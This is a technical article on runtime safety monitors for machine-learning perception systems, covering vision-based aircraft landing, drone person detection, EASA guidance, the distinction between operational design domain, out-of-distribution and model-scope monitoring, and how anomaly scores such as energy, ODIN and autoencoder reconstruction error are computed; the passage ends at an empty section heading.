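# Runtime safety monitors for machine-learning systems: watching inputs, predictions and actions

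## What a runtime monitor is and how its alarms are counted

A runtime safety monitor is a component that runs alongside a trained machine-learning model and checks each of its inputs, predictions or actions. The monitor accepts or rejects each one, and a rejection triggers a prepared reaction, such as braking or handing control to a person. Engineers build monitors mainly for systems whose wrong predictions can hurt someone, such as self-driving cars, surgical robots and aircraft. Monitors are also used on agents, which are systems in which a trained network chooses actions.

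Camera-based landing is a typical case. A neural network marks the four corners of the runway in an image from the aircraft's camera. The runway's size and location are on record, so the system can calculate the aircraft's position from the corners, and the autopilot steers by the result. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) shows an image in which the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The network estimates an uncertainty for every corner, but in conditions outside its training it can assign low uncertainty to a badly misplaced corner. Unless another component catches the error before the next control command, the autopilot steers by a false position.

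### Why testing beforehand is not enough

Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours on transport aircraft, and it has never relied on testing alone to meet that target. DO-178C, the standard for software on commercial aircraft, treats tests as one part of verification because they cannot show that errors are absent. The rest comes from specifications, design reviews and formal analysis, which assume that an engineer decided how the software should behave. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that this assumption does not hold for a neural network. Its behaviour comes from data, and in practice its developers often fall back on measuring its performance on held-out images.

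A full specification usually can't be written. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) try to define what a pedestrian detector should detect in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by a French industrial working group. The dictionary definition, "person going on foot", excludes people in wheelchairs. "Person" includes them but is defined in terms of "human", which is no easier to express in pixels, and each further definition depends on another. The training images therefore become part of the specification, along with any gaps in them.

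*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), names further obstacles. It is hard to trace a prediction back through the network to a reason. There are also too many possible inputs to cover. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that both landing networks take, holds 150,528 brightness values, each with 256 levels, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Finally, networks tend to be overconfident, so their errors do not reliably come with low confidence scores.

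A good test score does not guarantee good performance in deployment. Developers usually split one dataset into a training part and a test part, so both come from the same distribution, but a deployed robot encounters weather, places and objects that neither part contains. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, add that correct answers are not available during operation, so the robot's operators cannot simply keep measuring accuracy. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses one person in a million test cases. To apply that rate to real streets, its developers must assume that the streets are similar enough to the test data, and Delseny and colleagues found no practical method for checking this assumption.

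Ordinary test images cause errors too. The landing network that Valentin and colleagues trained for their 2026 paper had a median error of 1.9 pixels on test images but a mean error of 4.4, because a minority of obscured or partly cropped runways raised the mean. From several kilometres away, a runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the computed position by hundreds of metres.

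### The parts of a monitor

The monitored model is the trained model that the monitor watches. For each case, the monitor computes a number, called the score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a fixed value, called the threshold. The system then switches to its fallback. For camera-based systems, the fallback is often a human driver or an emergency stop, because engineers find it hard to build a simpler controller that works without using the neural network to perceive the scene.

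The 2025 landing system of Valentin and colleagues shows how a score and a threshold come about. Its monitor adapts receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, a method by which satellite-navigation receivers detect a faulty signal from its disagreement with the others. It proceeds as follows:

1. The network outputs four corners. Each has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, which makes eight measurements, and each measurement comes with a predicted standard deviation.
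2. A solver finds the position and orientation of the aircraft, six unknowns in all, that fit the eight measurements best.
3. The monitor projects the corners of the real runway back into the image from that position and compares them with the network's corners.
4. It divides the remaining differences by their standard deviations, squares them and adds them up. The sum is the score.

If the network's errors follow the bell curves it predicts, the score follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom. The designers can then derive the threshold from the false-alarm probability they will accept. A threshold of 9.2 gives a false alarm on one good image in a hundred, and 13.8 on one in a thousand. If the predicted standard deviations are too small, every score rises and more good images set off alarms.

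When the far end of the runway is 184 metres out of place, no aircraft position fits all four corners, and the score rises sharply. Valentin and colleagues imposed this same error on their validation images and got scores clearly separate from the normal ones. The fault they chose is the kind the check handles best. The monitor becomes less effective as the corner errors become more correlated. If they are perfectly correlated, the wrong corners can fit a wrong aircraft position exactly, and the monitor then raises no alarm.

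Engineers also have to define an error. A predicted class label is either right or wrong, but a predicted coordinate or steering angle is always at least slightly off, so they must set a tolerance before they can count errors.

The design is much older than deep learning. It comes from dependability engineering, the discipline that keeps systems in service despite faults, where such components have names like "safety bag" and "safety kernel". There, a monitor checks rules that specialists derive from an analysis of hazards. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that must not collide with a person. Engineers translate this requirement into a comparison between the robot's braking distance and the distance to the nearest obstacle in a laser scan. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who test three kinds of monitor on a runway detector in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring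 Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, write that the approach works well where sensors can measure the relevant states and specialists can formalise the hazards.

No simple formula over pixel values can distinguish a pedestrian from a lamp post in a camera image, and a car that stopped for every object in its laser scan would stop too often to be useful. Most monitors for neural networks therefore learn statistical patterns from data, as the networks do, and make their own mistakes.

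### What the monitored model computes

A classifier assigns its input to one class from a fixed list. Its developers train it by supervised learning, that is, on examples with the right answer attached. The network processes an image in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. Researchers call the activations of the hidden layers internal features, since they encode properties of the image such as edges, textures and parts of objects. From the last features the network computes one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits *z*₁ to *z*ₖ into positive numbers that add up to one:

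*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ))

The class with the largest value is the prediction, and that value is often used as the model's confidence. If the logits for runway, taxiway and road are 7, 2 and −3, softmax gives runway a confidence of 0.993. Logits of 2, −3 and −8 give the same confidence, even though each is five lower, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Given a photograph of a cow, the model would still assign runway, taxiway and road values that add up to one. Softmax normalises numbers, and nothing in the formula ensures that predictions with a confidence of 0.993 are right 993 times in a thousand.

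An agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image and the joint angles of a robot arm, and its policy, usually a trained network, maps the observation to an action. The action changes the agent's surroundings and therefore the next observation. One run from start to finish is called an episode. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries out actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the agent's long-term reward. In imitation learning, training adjusts the policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations, such as those of a person guiding the arm.

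A monitor for an agent can check the observation or the action. A shield, for example, blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a forbidden state. An agent's errors can build up over many steps even when no single step looks wrong, so researchers often count failed episodes instead of the wrong predictions they would count for a classifier.

### Where a monitor can look

Ferreira and colleagues distinguish four things a monitor can watch: the model's input, its internal activations, its output, and data from independent sensors. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance covers the first three and uses the term "situation representation" for what the model computes internally.

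Input monitors can run before the model does. Some use ordinary image processing to find water drops on the lens or unusual light. Others use a second network that has learned to compress and rebuild training images, and flag an image when the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. Engineers can develop such a monitor independently of the model. But the monitor then has no information about where that particular model fails, and two networks trained on the same data can learn different features and fail on different images.

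Internal activations hold such information. In 2026 Valentin and colleagues split the features of their landing network into 512 recurring patterns and trained a monitor to check which were active. Thirty-four patterns were enough to tell most images with a runway from images without one. This is a coarse test, because the researchers had cropped the images in the second group so that all four runway corners lay outside the picture. A network can also misplace the corners of a runway in full view. There is no agreed rule for which layer to watch, and the best choice varies with the dataset and the method.

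Output monitors range from a threshold on softmax confidence to checks that a prediction is plausible. For example, a monitor can flag an object that appears, vanishes and reappears in successive video frames, or four predicted runway corners that don't fit any possible view of the runway. Engineers can also run several networks on the same image and treat disagreement as a warning, if they have enough computing power.

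An independent sensor provides evidence that has not passed through the model. A laser scanner, for example, can locate the edges of the road and show that a network has labelled the pavement as road. The scanner helps with shapes and distances but is much less useful for questions of meaning, such as which of two similar signs is in the camera's view.

These monitors are external, meaning that engineers can add them to a finished model and a separate safety team can build them. A monitor that reads the model's internal activations is usually external too, because the term describes how engineers build the monitor, not what it reads. Other monitors are part of the model itself, which learns to output a measure of trust with each prediction. For example, the image classifier SelectiveNet learns to classify images and reject uncertain ones in the same training process. Joint training can improve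 performance on a given task, but any change to the monitor requires retraining the whole model. The 2025 landing system combines both designs, since its network outputs the standard deviations and the geometric check is external.

### Counting alarms

Every monitor that accepts or rejects is itself a classifier with two classes, and researchers evaluate it as one. A "positive" is an alarm. An alarm on a wrong prediction is a true positive, and an alarm on a correct prediction is a false positive, or false alarm. A wrong prediction without an alarm is a false negative, or missed error. Two rates follow:

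- The true positive rate is the share of wrong predictions that set off an alarm.
- The false positive rate is the share of correct predictions that set off an alarm.

A stricter threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Plotting the first against the second for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is called the AUROC. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The monitor with 34 patterns reached 0.96, so it correctly ranks a pair of images, one with a runway and one without, 96 times in 100. Many papers also report the true positive rate at the threshold that lets 95% of valid cases through.

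The usefulness of an alarm depends heavily on how often the monitored model is wrong, which none of these figures reflects. Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions, 1% of them wrong, and a monitor catches 95% of the errors with a false positive rate of 5%.

| | Prediction wrong | Prediction correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

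Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, about one in six. This share is the monitor's precision. With *e* for the model's error rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate, it equals

precision = *e* · TPR / (*e* · TPR + (1 − *e*) · FPR)

If the model were wrong on 20% of cases, about five alarms in six would be real. If its developers reduced its error rate to 0.1%, only about one alarm in 54 from the same monitor would be real. To make half the alarms real at an error rate of 1%, the designers would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to just under 1% and still catch as many errors. Overall accuracy doesn't show how many alarms are real. The monitor in the table gives the right verdict in 95% of cases, while a device that never raised an alarm would be right in 99%.

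The number of errors an operator sees in an hour also depends on how often the system has a chance to make one. Delseny and colleagues calculate this for missed obstacles. An error rate of one in a thousand means 0.06 failures an hour in a city, where a car meets an obstacle every minute, and 0.001 an hour in the countryside, where it meets one an hour. False alarms scale in the same way. The 2025 landing networks process 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop, so a false positive rate of 5% would mean an average of 1.5 to 3 false alarms a second, probably in bursts, since successive images look much alike.

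## Three meanings of a safe input: permitted, familiar, or correctly handled

Before engineers can count false alarms and missed errors, they have to decide which inputs should trigger an alarm. They can reject inputs from conditions that the designers excluded, inputs that differ from the training data, or inputs that the model gets wrong. These groups often overlap. A network trained on clear-weather photographs may well fail in fog, which its designers may also have excluded. But an input can belong to one group without belonging to the others, so a monitor built to detect one group can miss inputs from the other two.

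### Three sets of inputs

The operational design domain, a term from the car industry, is the set of conditions in which designers intend a system to work. They usually write it as limits on quantities such as position, speed and visibility. Dario and colleagues, for example, limit their runway detector to a cone of airspace in front of the runway. The aircraft must be 0.08 to 3 nautical miles away, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to the side. Its roll and yaw must stay within 10 degrees either way, and its nose must point between 0 and 8 degrees down. The domain also requires clear daylight, distinctive runway markings and a full view of the runway.

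Designers can also set limits on the image itself. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, describes a model that finds defects in photographs of welds. Experts defined its domain by image brightness, rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and workpiece shifts of up to 5 millimetres. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* instead defines the domain by consequences, as the conditions under which using the model does not endanger the system. Designers can't simply write these conditions down, so the paper's framework learns a monitor that predicts when the system is about to leave the domain.

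An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Nobody can write down the distribution of a set of photographs, so researchers treat the test images that accompany the training set as in-distribution and take out-of-distribution images from elsewhere. These can differ from the training data in two ways. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but their labels stay valid, as when rain, a new camera or low sun changes a picture of a runway. Under semantic shift, the content changes, for example because a new class of object appears or familiar objects interact in an unusual way.

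Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give the name "model scope" to the set of inputs on which a particular model is correct:

*D*_f = {*x* ∈ *X* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

Here *X* is the set of all possible inputs, *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction and Ω(*x*) is the right answer. The perfect monitor for *f* accepts every input in *D*_f and rejects all others. If the developers retrain the network, the model scope will probably change, and so will the perfect monitor. The in-distribution set stays the same, because it depends only on the task and the training data. Engineers can never list the whole model scope, because they would need the right answer for every possible input. They can only sample it with labelled data.

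A few cases from a runway detector show how the three sets differ:

| Input | In the design domain | In-distribution | In the model scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approach image, runway missed | yes | yes | no |
| Image from a badly focused camera, runway found | yes | no | yes |
| Sharp image from 4 nautical miles away, runway found | no | depends on the training images | yes |

In the last case, a monitor of the design domain rejects the image because of the aircraft's position, even though nothing is wrong with the image or the prediction. The image may even be familiar to the network. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images of LARD, a public dataset of synthetic runway approaches, against their landing cone and found that only 7,868 (64%) lay inside it. They removed the rest before training, but a developer who had used the whole dataset would have trained the network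 on thousands of views that the design domain excludes.

The opposite happened when they added blur, fog and noise to their test images. The aircraft's recorded position did not change, so their design-domain monitor could not detect the damage. Fog does break the domain's weather rule, but a monitor can check only the conditions it has measurements for. The dataset contains no weather records, and the monitor checked only the cone.

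The words "anomaly", "outlier" and "novelty" do not correspond to any of these sets. An outlier is a data point far from most others, and it can belong to the training data. Guérin and colleagues use "novelty" for an input whose right label is not among the model's classes, such as a frog shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. The model cannot be right about such an input, so every novelty lies outside the model scope. "Anomaly" is the loosest term, since researchers apply it both to unusual images and to unusual activity inside the network. Usage also varies between fields. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework that Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) propose for aircraft products, which has six categories of data: nominal data, outliers, inliers, novelties, edge cases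 and corner cases.

### Checking position, speed and weather

Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built a design-domain monitor and tested it in flight. Their example is an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing pad. A neural network detects people in images from a downward-facing camera. For the tests, the researchers used a six-rotor drone in place of the taxi. They set limits for the whole drone, called the operational domain, and narrower limits for the person detector, called its operational design domain.

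| | Limits for the drone | Limits for the person detector | What the monitor uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | satellite position and a terrain map |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | velocity from the flight controller |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° | orientation of the drone |
| Place | Cochstedt airfield | four overlapping zones on the airfield | satellite position |

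Each limit restricts something that affects the images. A person covers fewer pixels from greater heights, and the picture blurs at higher speeds. Tilting the camera changes the shape of a person seen from above. Restricting the flight to the airfield keeps the background uniform, without trees, streets or parked cars. The researchers based the values on the training images they had and on engineering judgement.

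Most of the checks are simple comparisons, though the height needs a conversion first. The satellite receiver reports height above a mathematical model of the Earth's shape, so the monitor looks up the terrain elevation at the drone's position and subtracts it. The monitor also checks whether the drone is inside its current zone and inside a corridor around the planned route. A timer warns if the drone takes too long to reach the next waypoint. Specialists can read and verify such rules, which Dario and colleagues count as an advantage over monitors that learn from data.

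Weather is harder to check. Torens and colleagues required daylight and good weather but had no sensor for either, so they met these conditions by choosing when to fly. A separate monitor computes the brightness, colour saturation, contrast and amount of edges in each image. This was the closest they came to a weather check, because low saturation can be a sign of haze. Torens and Gupta (2025) list rain, snow, fog and lighting among the conditions that a design domain can include. Jünger, Torens and colleagues (2025) point out in *Domain Transfer of ODD Monitoring from Aviation to Automotive* that fog in particular can make vision systems much less reliable.

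The team made twelve flights in October 2022, with mannequins in place of people. On several flights, they deliberately went outside the detector's limits by flying at 10 or 80 metres, at 15 metres per second, or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. They then labelled 587 randomly chosen images, which contained 684 objects to detect. Over all flights, the detector found 51% of the objects, and 74% of its detections were correct. In images from inside the design domain, it found 87% of the objects, and 96% of its detections were correct.

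These figures support the chosen limits, but the size of the gain depends on how often and how far the drone strayed outside them. A drone that nearly always flies at 40 metres would gain much less from the monitor. Even within the limits, the detector missed 13 objects in 100. The researchers counted a detection as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. Dario and colleagues require 70% for their runway detector, and by that standard some of the drone's correct detections could have counted as errors. The limits within which a model works well enough therefore depend on the overlap required as well as on the network.

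For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down, so it met the limits on height, speed and angle, but its images were blurred. The image monitor's edge measure was at most 0.01 on these images and at least 0.1 on those from flights inside the domain. Brightness, saturation and contrast hardly differed. Neither monitor was connected to the autopilot, so the flights tested only detection.

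### What European aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same division between the whole system and its learned part. In the second issue of its Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA asks for an operational domain for the system and an operational design domain for the "AI/ML constituent". This constituent is the trained model plus the hardware and software that prepare its inputs and process its outputs.

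Several of the paper's objectives, which Torens and colleagues quote, concern monitoring. A company that applies for approval should:

- define the parameters of the constituent's design domain and trace them to the operational domain where possible (objective DA-03);
- include design-domain monitoring, performance monitoring, detection of out-of-distribution inputs and data recording in the requirements (DA-02);
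- give the system the ability to check that its inputs stay within the specified limits, in both range and distribution (EXP-05);
- give it the ability to check that its outputs stay within specified limits of performance and confidence (EXP-06 and EXP-07);
- warn the user of unsafe operating conditions in time to act (EXP-19).

EASA's definition of the design domain refers to "range and distribution", so it covers how often values occur as well as their limits. It also allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another. A drone could stay between 20 and 50 metres on every flight and still leave the specified distribution if it spent nearly all its time at 49 metres. The design domain therefore includes part of what machine-learning researchers mean by "in-distribution".

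EASA also asks for evidence that testing has left no gaps inside the domain. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), the agency suggests dividing the parameter space into small cells and checking the data in each. Dividing each of the landing cone's six parameters into ten intervals would produce a million cells, and the 7,868 LARD images inside the cone would fall in fewer than 1% of them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that the agency offers little help with drawing the domain's boundaries. For now, EASA also excludes learned components from the two most critical assurance levels for aircraft equipment.

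The Concept Paper is guidance, not law. EASA took a first step towards formal rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) explains assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. Assurance includes performance monitoring, and EASA suggests that regulators ask how an operator will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment.

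In September 2026 the specifications were still a proposal. AIN had reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) that a second proposal extending the general framework to the separate fields of aviation would follow in 2026, but EASA's conference paper does not mention one. In June 2026 the agency published a draft third issue of the Concept Paper (EASA, 2026), which extends the paper to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate without a person present. The agency accepted comments on the draft until 12 August.

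### The argument for counting errors

EASA wants inputs to be familiar because test results carry over only to data from the same distribution. Its joint report with the Swiss company Daedalean, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), therefore calls a check of the input distribution an essential prerequisite for performance guarantees. These guarantees concern average performance, so a model that meets a guaranteed error rate of 6% can still misread individual familiar images.

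Guérin and colleagues use this kind of gap to argue that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. A monitor's purpose is to stop wrong predictions, and detecting unfamiliar inputs is only a substitute for that. Relying on this substitute means assuming that a network handles inputs like its training data correctly and fails on all others.

Familiarity is a poorly defined substitute because it has no sharp boundary. The researchers brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network called ResNet-34 had an accuracy of 0.937 on the original images, which fell to 0.804 at a brightness factor of two, 0.552 at three and 0.379 at four. Any of these steps could serve as the start of "out-of-distribution", yet at the first one the network is still right four times in five. It can also be unclear whether an image belongs to a known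 class. A dinosaur is plainly not among the ten, but at the highest brightness factor it is doubtful whether a washed-out picture of a dog should still be labelled "dog".

Geometry doesn't give a clear boundary either. Familiar images could be defined as weighted averages of training images, but Guérin and colleagues cite a result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that new images almost never meet this definition, because image data has so many dimensions. Even ordinary test images fail it, so only the training images are in-distribution beyond doubt. Human judgement is also an unreliable guide, because the images people find strange are not necessarily the ones a network gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues do offer one unambiguous definition, by which a set of images is out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This definition depends on the model, and a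 monitor can't use it to judge a single image because it applies only to whole sets.

Even if someone found the exact boundary, some inputs beyond it would still get correct predictions, because models generalise. The network recognised one of the cats even at the highest brightness, so a monitor that rejected that picture would raise a false alarm. Models also make wrong predictions on familiar inputs. The same network put an unaltered test photograph of a frog in the wrong class, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would accept that image and miss the error.

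Researchers can count a model's errors directly by running it on labelled datasets, so they don't need a substitute measure when they evaluate a monitor. This conclusion doesn't settle how to design monitors, because methods from both traditions work in much the same way. They fit a description of normal data to the training set and reject whatever deviates from it.

### What a perfect familiarity detector would miss

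To find out how much the difference matters, Guérin and colleagues used three image collections, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers of SVHN, as in-distribution data. They paired each with nine sets of out-of-distribution images. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained adversarial images, which an attacker has altered almost invisibly to make the network fail. This gave 27 datasets, and using each with two networks, a DenseNet and a ResNet, gave 54 test scenarios.

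They then simulated a perfect familiarity detector, which was possible because they knew which collection each image came from. They rejected every out-of-distribution image, accepted every other one, and counted how many of the network's errors this caught. For new classes, where familiarity should work best, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, so even a perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most of those scenarios. For altered and adversarial images, it missed a larger share and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

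The 93% depends heavily on the mix of images. The ResNet with an accuracy of 0.937 misclassifies 630 of 10,000 familiar images. If 10,000 images of new classes are added, the perfect detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. New classes may be much rarer in operation. If only 100 images of new classes are added, the same detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%.

The researchers also compared six published monitors on how well they recognised out-of-distribution images and how well they caught errors. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images, so a developer who chose by the usual out-of-distribution benchmark could pick the wrong monitor. For the other five monitors, the researchers used the threshold that gave the best balance of precision and recall. A developer can't know that threshold in advance, so the results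 probably overstate how well those five would perform in use.

Their argument also leads to a small improvement in how engineers fit a monitor. Outside-the-Box draws the smallest box that contains the internal features of the training images and rejects anything outside it. The ResNet misclassifies 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and in a two-dimensional plot of the features, these images tend to lie far from the rest of their class, so a few of them can stretch the box a long way. When the researchers left out the misclassified images, the average share of errors caught across the 54 scenarios rose from 75% to 77%. Precision stayed at 68% on average, although a statistical test found a slight decline. The gain is small but consistent, and it requires only a check of the training predictions.

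### Why the other two checks still have a use

Developers can count errors only in the data they have, so a monitor may score well on every labelled image and still fail in weather that nobody photographed. Guérin and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending that error tests include out-of-distribution images.

Dario and colleagues go further and keep all three notions, each with its own kind of monitor. Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet are authors of both papers, so this is a development of the earlier position more than an attack on it. The classification starts from what can go wrong:

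- A design-domain monitor targets inputs from conditions that the designers excluded. It usually applies written rules to data from additional sensors.
- An out-of-distribution monitor targets inputs that the designers permitted but the training data did not cover. It examines only the input and any accompanying measurements, and learns from the training set what is normal.
- A model-scope monitor targets errors on all remaining inputs, including familiar ones. It uses the model's internal features or its output.

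To keep these threats separate, the researchers assume that all in-distribution inputs fall within the design domain, which is true only if the developers choose training images from that domain. They also disregard correct predictions on inputs outside the domain, reasoning that the model should never receive such inputs.

Dario and colleagues define the second type more narrowly than usual. They count most published out-of-distribution detectors as model-scope monitors because these detectors read the network's features or confidence scores. An unusual pattern of features may come from a strange image or from an error in how the network processes an ordinary one, and the monitor can't distinguish the two cases. The boundary is still partly a matter of convention. Guérin and colleagues list adversarial images as a type of out-of-distribution data, while Dario and colleagues place them among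 the errors on in-distribution inputs.

The classification also suggests running the model-scope monitor last. This monitor depends on the model's features, which makes it sensitive to damaged images, so it helps to remove clearly abnormal images first.

The two papers differ most over correct predictions on inputs that the model could not be expected to get right. Guérin and colleagues count rejecting the over-bright cat as a false alarm. Dario and colleagues also see it as a drawback, but they accept it for corrupted images because such images are rare in practice. Whether that is reasonable depends on the fallback. A pilot who can see the runway can take over with little risk, but an emergency stop on a motorway is dangerous. On the runway detector, the three monitors together caught more errors than any one alone, but they also rejected many more of the images on which the model was correct.

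## How out-of-distribution and anomaly scores are computed

Out-of-distribution detectors compute how badly each new image fits a description of the training images. The description can cover the images themselves, the model's outputs or its internal activations, and this choice largely determines how much computation the detector needs and which changes it can detect. Papers differ in the sign they give the scores; here, a higher score always means a less familiar input.

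### Scores from the image alone

The simplest detectors reduce an image to a few numbers. Dario and colleagues used four for their runway detector: brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges, and entropy, which measures how evenly the pixels spread over the possible brightness levels. If *p*ₖ is the share of pixels at level *k*, then

entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

The entropy is 0 for a uniformly grey picture and 8 for one that uses all 256 levels equally. The researchers computed the four numbers for every training image, fitted a curve to each number's values and set limits that exclude the most extreme ones, such as the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of its four numbers falls outside these limits.

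On ordinary test images, the monitor did little to catch errors. The runway detector was wrong on 20% of all images and 21% of those the monitor rejected, so rejecting images at random would have worked about as well. Damaged images set off many more alarms, but the alarms had little to do with whether the detector failed. With the mildest added noise, the monitor rejected 99.8% of the images, although the detector still got 68% right. A medium blur, like the view through frosted glass, nearly doubled the detector's errors, yet the monitor rejected no more images than before and caught only 16% of the errors.

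Separate limits also miss odd combinations. A picture can be dark and full of edges, with both values inside their limits, even if no training image combined the two. An isolation forest checks the numbers jointly. It consists of many random trees, each built from a sample of training images. A tree picks a property and a cut-off at random, splits the sample there, and repeats this within each part until every image is alone. An unusual image ends up alone after few splits. If *h* is the average number of splits it needs and *c*(*n*) is the number expected in a tree of *n* images, then

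score = 2^(−*h* / *c*(*n*))

For trees of 256 images, *c* is about 10.2. An image that needs 10.2 splits gets a score of 0.5, and one that needs only four gets 0.76.

Neither method captures much about what is in the picture. A horse and a cow in the same field can have the same brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges.

### Autoencoders and simulated driving

Autoencoders, the networks that compress and rebuild images, work with the whole picture. An autoencoder has practised only on training images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. If it turns an image *x* with width *W*, height *H* and *C* colour channels into *x*′, the score is the average squared difference:

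score = (1 / *WHC*) Σ (*x* − *x*′)²

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) used this score to warn before simulated cars left the road or hit something. Neural networks trained to imitate a human driver steered the cars. The monitor, SelfOracle, was trained to reconstruct camera images recorded on sunny laps. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the reconstruction errors and set the threshold from the false-alarm rate they would accept. For one autoencoder, the curve had a shape parameter of 15, which puts the threshold at 1.46 times the average error for a false-alarm rate of 5%, and at 1.70 times for 1%. SelfOracle averages the error over several frames so that a single odd frame doesn't cause an alarm.

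The test drives added darkness, rain, snow and fog. DAVE-2, a steering network from Nvidia, had 196 stretches of driving that led up to a crash or a departure from the road. At the 5% setting, a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over its compressed codes, gave a warning in 149 of them (76%). It also raised 304 alarms that were not followed by a crash, so about two-thirds of its alarms were false under these conditions. At the 1% setting, it caught 107 of the 196. A convolutional autoencoder caught only 6 at the 5% setting, possibly because an autoencoder can become so good at reconstructing images that it rebuilds a rainy road as easily as a sunny one.

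In a later retest, this approach worked less well when the driving network was faulty than when the weather was bad. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) scored SelfOracle out of 100 on a measure that combines precision with the share of failures caught and gives the latter much more weight. SelfOracle scored 92 in extreme weather and 76 in moderate weather, but only 57 in sunny weather with a faulty driving network, where an ensemble of 50 driving networks scored 93. A badly trained network receives ordinary images until the car starts to leave the lane. Consistent with this, SelfOracle caught 82% of these failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead, and preventing them takes about three seconds.

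Researchers still use autoencoders as baselines. *EvoEye* (2026) includes one for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. That autoencoder reconstructs the internal messages of Apollo's software modules instead of camera images.

### Scores from the output

A classifier computes its logits anyway, so a detector that reads only these costs almost nothing. The oldest score of this kind is one minus the largest softmax value. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which the energy score keeps:

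energy = −log(exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ))

If one image produces the logits (4, 1, 0) and another produces (10, 7, 6), both have a top softmax value of 0.936, because the logits differ only by a constant. The exponentials of the first image's logits sum to 54.6 + 2.7 + 1 = 58.3, whose logarithm is 4.07, so its energy is −4.07. The second image's logits are each six higher, so its energy is six lower, at −10.07. With a threshold of −7, the monitor would reject the first image and accept the second. The idea is that familiar images usually contain many features that the network responds to, and these raise at least one logit.

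ODIN, a method from 2018, keeps the softmax but makes two changes. It divides the logits by a temperature *T*, often 1,000, before computing the largest softmax value *p*:

*p* = exp(*z*ₘₐₓ / *T*) / Σ exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*)

At such a high temperature, *p* depends mainly on how far the top logit lies above the average logit. ODIN then shifts every pixel by a small step *ε* in the direction that increases *p*, and runs the network again on the altered image:

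*x*̃ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ log *p*)

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how *p* changes with each pixel. This step tends to raise confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them. Temperature scaling does not restore the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. At *T* = 10, for instance, the logits (4, 1, 0) and (10, 7, 6) both give a maximum probability of 0.415. The original method also needs some out-of-distribution images to choose its settings, but Ferreira and colleagues describe a later version that does not.

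### Scores from the activations

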